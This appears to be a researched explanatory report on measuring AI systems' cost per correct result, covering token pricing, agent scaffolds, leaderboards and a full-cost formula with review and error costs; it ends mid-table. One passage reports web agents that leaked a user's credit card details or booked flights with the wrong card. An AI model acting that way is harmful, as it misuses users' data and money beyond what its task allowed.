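# Measuring AI capability per dollar, including the cost of errors and review

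## What must be paid for when an AI system does a task?

Researchers usually measure an AI system's capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Accuracy is the share of tasks the system gets right, and it does not include what the answers cost. One system may reach a given score with a few cents of computing per task and another with several dollars. Whoever uses either system also pays for checking the results, redoing the bad ones and the damage from errors that nobody notices. Measures of capability per dollar differ mainly in how many of these costs they include.

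### Tokens, agents and scaffolds

These AI systems run on large language models, which process text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, and the inference cost is what a user pays for the computing. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the model reads), cached input (text it has already processed, at a discount) and output (what it writes). OpenAI's enterprise rate card runs from $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with GPT-6 Luna to $10 and $50 with GPT-6 Astra, and a few specialised models cost more. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. The charge for a request is the sum of the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its rate. At Astra's rates, with cached input at $1, a run that reads 50,000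 fresh tokens, rereads 500,000 cached ones and writes 20,000 costs $0.50 + $0.50 + $1.00 = $2 (own arithmetic).

Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers bill that reasoning as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of such runs.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and instructions and keeps the process going. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes a loop in which the scaffold starts each turn by sending the model the task, a description of the tools and the complete history of the run. The model returns either a tool request or a final answer. If it requests a tool, the scaffold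 runs it, adds the result to the history and sends everything again.

An agent rereads its growing history at each step, so it reads far more than it writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems and found that the agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. The pattern persisted in 693 runs that Li and colleagues logged in 2026, where 99% of the tokens were input, nearly all of it cached. Token counts are a poor stand-in for dollars because input, cached input and output are priced so differently. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the spending in coding runs with the model Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort.

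### From the price of a token to the cost of a result

People use the word "cost" for at least four different figures. Buyers often choose models by the price per token, which is the easiest to look up, but what they pay depends on the cost per task, the average inference cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices for input and output, and they tied on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and cost $3.26, while Fable 5.1 used about 78,000 and cost $7.63. The cost per task can also vary widely for a single model at the same price per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.82 per task at the lowest level and $3.26 at the highest.

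A model with a lower list price can cost more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in pairs on nine sets of tasks in March 2026 and found such reversals in 21.8% of the comparisons. Leaving out reasoning tokens cut the number of reversals by 70%. A later version of the paper, with twelve sets of tasks, raised the share of reversals to 32%. List prices still gave the right order about two times in three, and a large gap in list price can outweigh a difference in how much the models write. In a 50-task benchmark run reported in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5, but its run cost $2, compared with $50 for Opus. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found an even wider gap in cost among agents that work with data, at $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents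 with a GLM model.

Cost per task is also an average over runs that vary widely in cost, and the user pays for a run even when it fails. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

The cost per correct result is the expected spending to obtain one correct result, including failed attempts. If each attempt costs $2 and has an independent 70% chance of success, the cost per correct result is $2 / 0.7 = $2.86 (own arithmetic). Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones. In a comparison of seven scaffolds on one software task, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. That study computes its main cost figures from completed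 runs only and reports the completion rate separately. *AIChipBench* (2026), a chip design benchmark, instead divides the cost of all attempts by the number of accepted designs. Both methods are defensible, but they can give quite different costs for the same runs.

Any such figure depends on someone being able to tell a correct result from a wrong one. Li and colleagues say their own formula does not cover an incorrect result that passes for a correct one.

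### The rest of the bill

A checker or a reviewer has to tell good results from bad ones. A checker is an automatic test, or another model, that accepts or rejects a result. A reviewer is a person who accepts, corrects or rejects it. A checker costs little to run, but somebody has to build it. Li and colleagues had to write and calibrate a verification script for every new type of task, and they name labour as their largest cost, one "which no meter records". Such set-up work is worth paying for only if the cost can be spread over many similar tasks.

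Each result, by contrast, takes up a reviewer's time. *ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software work by agents, multiplies the number of review checkpoints by the hours each one takes and by the reviewer's hourly cost. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, a twelve-minute review costs $20 (own arithmetic). *ACEM* also multiplies hours by hourly cost to estimate the repair cost, which is the cost of correcting or redoing a rejected result, and weights it by the chance of rejection.

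A missed error is one that passes every check and takes effect, and it can cost far more than the rest of the task. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines a price of error as the most a user would pay to avoid one error, and it also puts a price on waiting. For medical note-taking, it suggests a price of error above $100 and a price of waiting of perhaps $1 a minute, equivalent to a wage of $60 an hour. For product search in an online shop, it puts the price of error at perhaps $1, but every extra tenth of a second drives customers away. Such prices are hard to set, especially for rare and severe errors.

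Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put most of these items into one model. In it, a delegated task costs the AI's run, plus the effort of verifying the output, plus the worker's time for redoing whatever errors the verification caught. The loss from the failures that remain comes on top. With waiting time added, the expected bill for one delegated task is:

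**Full cost = A + V + (1 − p) × d × R + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × E + W**

Here A is the inference cost of the attempt, V the review cost, p the probability that the AI's result is right, d the share of wrong results that the reviewer catches, R the repair cost, E the price of error and W the cost of waiting. If the reviewer also rejects a share f of good results, the formula has another term, p × f × R.

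In a hypothetical example, a person would charge $100 for a task. The AI's attempt costs $2 and the review costs $20. The AI is right 70% of the time. The reviewer catches 90% of the bad results and rejects no good ones. A person redoes each caught failure for $100, and the delay costs nothing.

| Item | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI attempt | | $2 |
| Review | | $20 |
| Repair of caught failures | 30% × 90% × $100 | $27 |
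| **Bill before missed errors** | | **$49** |
| Missed errors at $500 each | 30% × 10% × $500 | $15 |
| **Full bill at $500** | $49 + $15 | **$64** |
| Missed errors at $5,000 each | 30% × 10% × $5,000 | $150 |
| **Full bill at $5,000** | $49 + $150 | **$199** |

With the same model, accuracy and reviewer, using the AI saves about a third of the person's fee in one case and costs twice the fee in the other. Using the AI costs the same as paying the person when a missed error costs $1,700 (own arithmetic).

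The last of the four figures, the full cost per accepted result, also comes from the bill. It is everything spent on a batch of tasks, including the damage from missed errors, divided by the number of results the user ends up accepting. In the example, every task ends with an accepted result, whether the AI's or the person's, so this cost is $64 or $199. The cost per correct result is much lower, at $2.86.

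### What an accuracy score leaves out

If each missed error costs $500, halving the price of tokens in the example would save $1. A model that cost five times as much to run but was right 80% of the time would reduce the total cost from $64 to $58 (own arithmetic). Zellinger and Thomson similarly conclude from tests on mathematics questions that, for work of any consequence, accuracy usually matters more than inference cost. This seems to support ranking systems by accuracy after all.

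Equally accurate systems can have very different costs. Suppose a second system is also right 70% of the time, but its mistakes look plausible and the reviewer catches only half of them. Before missed errors are counted, it costs less than the first system, $37 against $49, because the reviewer finds fewer errors to repair. Counting each missed error at $500 raises its cost to $112 (own arithmetic). An accuracy score also doesn't measure whether a system's rare errors are harmless or ruinous.

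A model's score also depends on how much is spent running it, so the score is incomplete without that figure. Li and colleagues saw one model pass 1 of 48 attempts at building a simulation, and then 32 of 62 after they doubled the number of tokens it could write.

### Charging the person as well

The $100 on the human side of the comparison is incomplete too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from OpenAI, values each task at the hours an expert needs times the median wage for the occupation. That is a sensible price for the labour, but it leaves out the cost of the expert's mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson cite an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year, and Huang and colleagues set the human worker's success rate below 100%, so even the redone work may be wrong.

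Reviewing human work also costs money and is far from exact. In *GDPval*, experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison of finished work, and two experts agreed on the ranking only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement surely reflects taste, since the graders also weighed style and format.

How much this matters depends on whether anybody checks the person's work. Suppose the person in the example is wrong 5% of the time, including when redoing the AI's failures. If nobody reviews human work, the person costs $100 plus 5% of the cost of an error. The AI route costs $49 plus 4.35% of the cost of an error, so it is cheaper whatever an error costs. If the same $20 reviewer also checks all human work, again catching 90% of the errors, and redoing the work always fixes the human errors caught, the person becomes cheaper once a missed error costs more than about $2,600 (own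 arithmetic). The threshold was $1,700 with a faultless, unreviewed person.

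## How do leaderboards report cost alongside accuracy?

A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark. Early leaderboards for agents rarely listed cost, so a developer could move up the rankings by paying for more computing. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed how much waste the missing cost figures could hide. In spring 2024 they reran three agents with some of the best reported scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, alongside a few much simpler systems.

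The three agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) run the code a model has written on the example tests that come with the problem. If it fails, they debug it, explore other ways of writing it, or have the model reflect on its mistake before another attempt. The simpler systems just try again. "Retry" calls the same model until the code passes the tests, up to five times. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, between attempts. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails.

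Warming's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than the GPT-3.5 version of LDB and cost less than half as much.

Reporting cost matters even to researchers who don't care about saving money. A higher score may come from a better design or just from more attempts, and readers can't tell which without knowing the cost. When a checker can pick out a good answer, accuracy rises with the number of attempts. For example, the programming system AlphaCode solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

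The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on short problems with ready-made tests, and its findings about particular designs are now dated. Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o with retries and reflection even when both used the same amount of computing. They also say that planning and debugging may be worthwhile on harder tasks. The case for publishing costs doesn't depend on either point.

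### Reading a cost-accuracy frontier

The usual way to show both figures is a plot with cost on one axis and accuracy on the other. The cost-accuracy frontier, or Pareto frontier, consists of the systems for which no alternative is both cheaper and at least as accurate. To find it, start with the cheapest system and move up in price, keeping each system that is more accurate than everything cheaper. Here are five invented systems:

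| System | Cost per task | Accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40% | Yes |
| B | $0.50 | 44% | Yes, unless users can mix A and C |
| C | $2.00 | 75% | Yes |
| D | $6.00 | 72% | No: C is cheaper and more accurate |
| E | $8.00 | 80% | Yes |

B passes the test, but a user can do better without B. Sending a random 79% of tasks to A and the other 21% to C also costs $0.50 per task on average, and gets about 47% right (own arithmetic). Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier as straight lines between the best systems, here A, C and E, and leave out anything below the lines.

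A frontier rules out bad choices, but it doesn't show whether C or E is better for a particular user. E costs $6 more per task and gets five more tasks right in every hundred, so each additional correct result costs $120 (own arithmetic). A user who loses $50 whenever a task goes wrong is better off with C, and one who loses $500 is better off with E. The plot doesn't show this loss, which depends on the user's work.

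The points are also estimates. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points (own arithmetic), so D may be more accurate than C and belong on the frontier. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues exclude a system from the frontier only if another is significantly better on both cost and accuracy. Most published frontiers just connect the measured averages.

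### What the frontiers of 2025 looked like

Many of the same researchers then built a leaderboard on these principles. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The same software recorded the tokens and cost of every run, with prices as of 24 September 2025.

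On the average benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive model was on it in only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the small model o4-mini scored 30%, the same as GPT-5, at about a fifth of the cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven benchmarks, but it was by far the cheapest model to run, and a very cheap model needs only a modest score to be on it.

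The best-known finding concerns reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher setting with a lower one, or with none, for four models in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong. If effort made no difference, chance would put about 18 of the 36 in that group, and more once ties count (own arithmetic). The comparison shows that users could not rely on extra spending to improve accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether the extra reasoning did any harm. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

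Newer models' scores rise more consistently with reasoning effort, at least on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In September 2026, the firm tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The model's score rose from 58 at the lowest level to 66 at the highest, but its output grew elevenfold, and the last few points were expensive.

### Current leaderboards

Artificial Analysis made cost a standard part of its index in June 2026. In the first figures, higher-scoring models cost much more per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 for $0.04 per task, GPT-5.5 scored 55 for $0.99, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 for $1.78 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 for $3.25.

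The index combines several benchmarks, and so does its cost figure. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm multiplies the tokens that a model used on each benchmark by their prices, divides by the number of tasks, and averages the results with the weights that the benchmarks have in the index:

**Cost per index task = sum over benchmarks of w × C / n**

Here C is the cost of running a benchmark, n is its number of tasks, and w is its weight. A benchmark with long, expensive tasks can make up most of the sum even if its weight is small.

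On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. By then, most of the models on the frontier were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as the older GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task, mostly because its list prices are a fifth of the older model's. On the firm's separate index for coding agents, Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, but several effort levels of the two new models were still on that index's frontier because they were cheap for their scores.

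The index combines pass rates, a measure of how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, and a rescaled rating from head-to-head comparisons, so a score of 57 doesn't mean that a model gets 57% of its tasks right. Readers can use the score to rank models, but dividing a model's cost by it doesn't give the cost per correct result.

#### AA-Briefcase

The head-to-head rating comes from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work that makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks in four projects, each covering several simulated weeks. The agent has to read through emails, chat logs, transcripts and data exports, some of them contradictory, and produce files such as financial models and board presentations.

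Grading has three parts, all done by AI models acting as judges. In the first, a judge marks each requirement in a rubric as passed or failed. The other two compare two models' submissions for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a panel of three judges for each kind of grading, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit bias towards models related to the judge. One panel member decides each verdict, and the same judge always marks a given rubric item.

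The firm combines everything into an Elo rating, a scale first used for chess players. On the usual version of the scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons (own arithmetic). The rating ranks the models but doesn't measure whether their work is good enough to use. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

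Cost per task at launch varied about 800-fold, from around $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Fable 5. None of the cheapest models came close to the best ratings. Nearer the top, GLM-5.2 came within about 90 points of Claude Opus 4.8 for less than a quarter of the cost.

A month later the firm tested a new model at several levels of effort, with the results in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026):

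| System | Cost per task | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | $10.41 | 1606 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | $14.26 | 1693 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | $17.79 | 1720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $22.30 | 1574 |

Fable 5 was no longer on the frontier, because all three settings of Opus 5 cost less and scored higher. Within Opus 5, raising effort from high to extra-high gained about 23 points per additional dollar, and raising it again to maximum gained about 8 (own arithmetic).

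In early December 2026, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* were Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a rating of 1811, Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. Each rating has a margin of about ten points either way, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, though Sonnet's lead over Fable is larger than the margins. These ratings aren't directly comparable with those in the July table. Opus 5 at maximum effort had 1720 in July, 1685 in September and 1653 in December. The firm changed how it fits the ratings, and new competitors also shift them. A model can therefore move up or down on a plot of rating against cost without any change in its work.

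#### Real sessions and whole systems

Benchmark tasks may not resemble what people ask for. Agent Arena avoids that problem by measuring costs in its users' sessions. Arena, the company behind it, analysed more than 1.7 million sessions and split them into tasks. A task may take several exchanges, and it ends when the user has what they wanted and moves on to something else.

Averaging over all these tasks would penalise popular models. Users stay longer with a model they like, and later tasks in a session cost more because the model processes a longer history. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of each session. This makes the comparison fairer, but presumably understates what people pay when they work in one long session.

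Arena lets users view the frontier at the 25th, 50th or 95th percentile of cost per task. A cheap task might be an illustration that takes a few seconds, a typical task might be a simple web page that takes minutes, and an expensive task might be a mobile app that takes hours. A model that is economical in the median session may not be economical in long sessions, which can account for most of the spending, and a single average would hide this difference. The drawback of using real sessions is that different models get different tasks, and Arena says its figures do not come from a controlled benchmark.

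*The Open Agent Leaderboard* instead ranks combinations of a model and a scaffold, averaged over six established benchmarks. Its published top five, all with models from late 2025, were:

| Scaffold | Model | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
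| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

The last system is as accurate as the one above it but costs nearly six times as much. The other four are all on the simple frontier, but splitting tasks between systems beats two of them. Sending 47% of tasks to the first system and the rest to the Gemini system costs the same as Smolagent, $4.39, and succeeds about 67% of the time (own arithmetic). Claude Code is about five points less accurate than a mix that costs the same. That leaves only the cheapest and the most accurate systems for a user willing to split tasks, and each additional success from the more accurate one costs about $72 (own arithmetic).

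Anthropic has since released several newer models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the table is out of date as a buying guide. But it still shows the effect of the scaffold. With Opus 4.5, the cost per task ranged from $3.78 to $8.54 across scaffolds, and the success rate from 62% to 73%.

### How reliable is the dollar figure?

A figure such as $3.76 per task looks like a measurement, but it depends on several choices by whoever calculated it.

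#### Which price?

Artificial Analysis uses pay-per-token prices, either the developer's own or the median across the companies that host the model. Few large users pay exactly those prices. *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026) lists some alternatives available in August 2026. Solovey runs DoiT, which sells help with cloud bills and so has an interest in the subject, but the price lists are easy to check. OpenAI charged half price for work that could wait up to 24 hours and about 2.5 times the normal price for faster service, so the same request could cost about five times as much on the faster service. An introductory discount cut the cost of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2.29 to $1.53 per index task. Large customers also negotiate their own prices.

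The cost per task under a subscription can differ even more from list prices. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and completes 500 tasks that would cost $2 each at per-token prices pays 40 cents a task, a fifth of the leaderboard figure (own arithmetic). Someone who completes 50 tasks a month on the same plan pays $4 each. If the provider's computing costs for the heavier user exceed the fee, it is subsidising that customer, perhaps with money from subscribers who use the service less.

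Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees suit chat, where a typical user's usage is predictable, but not agents, which can use a great many tokens even on a simple task. They expect usage-based pricing to remain the most practical option for agents. List prices are therefore the better basis for a public comparison, since anyone can buy at them, but they can differ greatly from what a particular user pays.

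#### How much of the input was cached?

Agents keep rereading their history, so the discount for cached input can determine how much they cost to run. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase of their runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite its low price per token. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis calculated that, with this cut, the model cost $3.76 per index task instead of about $5.16.

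The result is sensitive to the cache hit rate, the share of input that qualifies for the discount. For a run with a million input tokens, at $10 per million for fresh input and $0.25 for cached, the input costs about $1.23 with a 90% hit rate and $2.20 with 80% (own arithmetic, excluding the fee for writing to the cache). Artificial Analysis applies a typical hit rate from continuing measurements of each model, rather than the rate from the benchmark run. That is probably closer to what customers experience, but it means that the published cost can change even when nobody has rerun the benchmark.

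#### When was it calculated?

Providers change prices often. OpenAI had cut the price of its model o3 by 80% by the time Kapoor and colleagues published the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. A cut of that size can put a model on the frontier without any technical progress. The paper also drew frontiers using tokens instead of dollars, and these looked quite different. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks, but on the dollar frontier in only one.

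Updating a leaderboard can reverse its cost ranking. Solovey compared Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents at two dates. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.10 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $4.82. By 10 August, after the firm had updated prices and refreshed runs, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $5.63 and GPT-5.5 about $5.05.

Smaller shifts in reported cost occur even when the list price stays the same. In Solovey's figures, Fable 5's cost per index task rose from $2.75 in August to $3.14 in September, with no change in its token prices. Its cost on AA-Briefcase fell from more than $31 in June to $22.30 in July. Changes like these could come from a new estimate of the cache hit rate or from rerunning the benchmark.

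The largest jumps in reported cost come from changes in the tasks. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per index task and scored 66 at its release on 1 September 2026. A later comparison from the same month put the cost at $7.63, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page now gives $10.85 and a score of 50. The model's list prices for input and output had not changed. The June version of the index did not include AA-Briefcase, and the current one does. Opus 5 cost $17.79 on AA-Briefcase in July. At a weight of 15%, that would add $2.67 to its cost per index task, more than the $2.34 per task that the whole index cost in September (own arithmetic). Costs from different versions of an index should not be plotted together.

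#### Which scaffold?

A dollar figure on a leaderboard is the cost of a model and a scaffold together. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold, and their accuracies were two percentage points apart. The models differ as well as the scaffolds, so the ninefold gap in cost can't all be due to the scaffold. In 20 of 24 comparisons that held the model fixed, a general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than a specialised one, but it was usually less accurate.

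Developers also tune their scaffolds to their own models. Solovey's coding comparison ran the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. Many customers use the models this way, but it is hard to tell how much of any cost difference comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Artificial Analysis uses one open-source scaffold for all models on AA-Briefcase, which makes the models easier to compare, though the scaffold may suit some better than others.

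#### How much do costs vary from run to run?

Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four identical runs typically costs about twice as much as the cheapest, which may make precise rankings difficult. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured a spread of 1.34 times when it repeated coding tasks with identical instructions, and no change to the wording changed the spread. The two results are consistent if one standard deviation is a factor of 1.34, because the most expensive of four runs should then cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest (own arithmetic).

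Averaging removes most of this noise. A spread of about 30% on each task shrinks to about 3% in the average over 91 tasks of similar cost (own arithmetic), which is much smaller than the twofold or tenfold differences between models. Averaging helps somewhat less on real benchmarks. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive problems also varied the most, and a few of those can dominate an average. Because AA-Briefcase runs each task only once, small cost gaps between neighbouring models may be noise, but the large gaps are reliable.

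The variation matters much more to someone running a single task, and it's hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. Experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty also predicted token use only weakly. Among four runs on the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reread and re-edited the same files.

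#### Who pays for the grading?

The cost per task on AA-Briefcase covers only the tokens of the model under test. Artificial Analysis pays for the judges, one of which is Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, and for the experts who spent months writing the tasks and rubrics. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before they built common software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. They also had a model search the logs for shortcuts and dangerous actions, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

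A comparison of models can reasonably leave out these costs, since they are about the same for every model. But the omission misleads buyers who treat the figure as the price of finished work. A buyer's own task has no rubric or panel of judges, so someone has to check whether the result is right, which adds to the cost.

### The parts of the bill that are missing

These leaderboards publish the inference cost of an attempt, which is A in the full-cost formula, and a measure of quality. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and the Open Agent Leaderboard, this measure is close to p, the chance that the result is right. On AA-Briefcase and Agent Arena, it is a rating or a relative score, which can't be used in the formula.

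None of these leaderboards includes the cost of review (V) or repair (R), or the share of wrong results that a reviewer would catch (d). Two models can therefore appear at the same point on the plot even if one model's work takes a person much longer to check.

Leaderboards also leave out the price of an error, E, and most scoring rules treat all failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues describe two web agents that both score zero on a task, one because it declined to answer and the other because it leaked the user's credit card details. In the logs, they found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. Some newer benchmarks partly address this problem. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on business software, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule, however many objectives it completed. This lowers a careless agent's score but doesn't put a dollar value on the damage.

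Some leaderboards report waiting time, W, in minutes. Claude Opus 5 took 36 minutes per AA-Briefcase task at maximum effort and 26 at high effort. At the $1 a minute that Zellinger and Thomson suggest for medical notes, the extra ten minutes would cost $10, more than the $7.38 difference in inference cost (own arithmetic). The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* omits time because running hundreds of machines in parallel distorted the measurements.

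Set-up costs are also missing. *AI Agents That Matter* separates the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of each run, and shows how spending more on one can reduce the other. Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts on a question-answering benchmark, which cut the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama 3, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks. A leaderboard that counts only the variable cost would include these savings but omit the cost of the search.

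Organisations that run models on their own hardware have no token bill to calculate costs from. Li and colleagues note that a local run can last forty minutes and fail without appearing on any invoice. The run still uses electricity, a simulator licence and an engineer's time.

### What a cost report has to state

Most of the discrepancies above would be harmless if each dollar figure came with enough detail to recalculate it. The most important detail is the number of tokens per task, split into fresh input, cache reads, cache writes and output, with reasoning tokens counted as output. Leaderboards should also give the price of each kind of token, the date of the price list, the service tier, any discount, and whether the cache hit rate was measured in the run or assumed.

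A model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with another version without notice, and that resellers could offer differently compressed versions under one name. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, requests that triggered a safety filter went to older Claude models, which wrote about 4% of the output. A cost report should therefore give the exact model version, the provider, the effort setting and any fallback model. It should also give the scaffold's version, its tools, and its limits on turns, tokens and retries.

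A leaderboard should state the benchmark version, the number of runs per task, the mean and spread of costs, and whether the total cost includes runs that failed, crashed or hit a limit. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* found that failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, so leaving them out makes an agent look cheaper than it is. The leaderboard should also state how the grader decided what was correct and whether the total includes the cost of grading.

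Reporting token counts by type keeps old results usable when prices change, because readers can recalculate the cost without repeating the experiment. Suppose the average run uses 60,000 fresh input tokens, 900,000 cached input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. At $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens, respectively, it costs $2.75. If the provider lowers those prices to $8, $0.40 and $40, the same run costs $1.84 (own arithmetic).

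## What does one correct result cost once failures are counted?

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) built an economic framework around the cost per correct result, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. It used this ratio to compare language models with each other and with human experts. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. *Efficient Agents* (2025) had already adopted the ratio to compare agents.

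### Why the formula divides by the success rate

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the user stops at the first correct answer. The user always pays for a first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − p, for a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1 / p

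If an attempt costs A on average, the expected spending on one correct answer is

**Cost-of-pass = A / p**

For a model that is never right, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

The cost per run, A, has to be averaged over passing and failing runs. Li and colleagues write the cost of one correct result, A / p, as the cost of a passing run plus (1 − p) / p times the cost of a failing run, where p is the share of runs that pass. If passing runs cost $2, failing runs cost $3 and p is 25%, a correct result costs $2 + 3 × $3 = $11. Averaging only the passing runs would give $2 / 0.25 = $8 (own arithmetic).

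### The frontier cost-of-pass

For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert. They call this the frontier cost-of-pass and average it over the problems in a benchmark. Including the expert shows whether the models save money compared with human labour, and keeps the average finite when no model can solve a problem.

The approach comes from the economist Michael Farrell, who in 1957 proposed measuring producers against a frontier of best practice. In his theory, a producer is technically efficient if it can't reduce any input without reducing output, and price efficient if it uses the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. A producer that is both has the lowest possible cost per unit. In *Cost-of-Pass*, the unit of output is a correct solution and the inputs are tokens, priced by the provider. Because models sometimes produce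 incorrect solutions, Erol and colleagues also draw on later economic work that treats production as partly random. *Cost-of-Pass* mainly takes the idea of a frontier from Farrell, and doesn't split a model's excess cost into his two kinds of inefficiency.

The expert's price is an hourly rate multiplied by the time a problem takes. For AIME, an American mathematics competition, contest rules allow about 12 minutes per problem and specialised tutors charge up to $100 an hour, so an answer costs $20. Erol and colleagues used the top of each price range so that they could plausibly assume the expert is nearly always right.

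### What ten models cost in 2024 and early 2025

The experiments covered ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025. Three were lightweight models costing less than $1 per million tokens, three were large general-purpose models, and four were reasoning models. Each model made eight attempts at up to 128 problems from each of six datasets. This table shows the model with the lowest average cost on each dataset when the expert is available as a fallback:

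| Dataset | Expert's price | Cheapest model | Class | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | Llama 3.1 8B | Lightweight | $0.00005 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | $3.50 | o3-mini | Reasoning | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions about social bias) | $0.10 | GPT-4o | Large | $0.006 |
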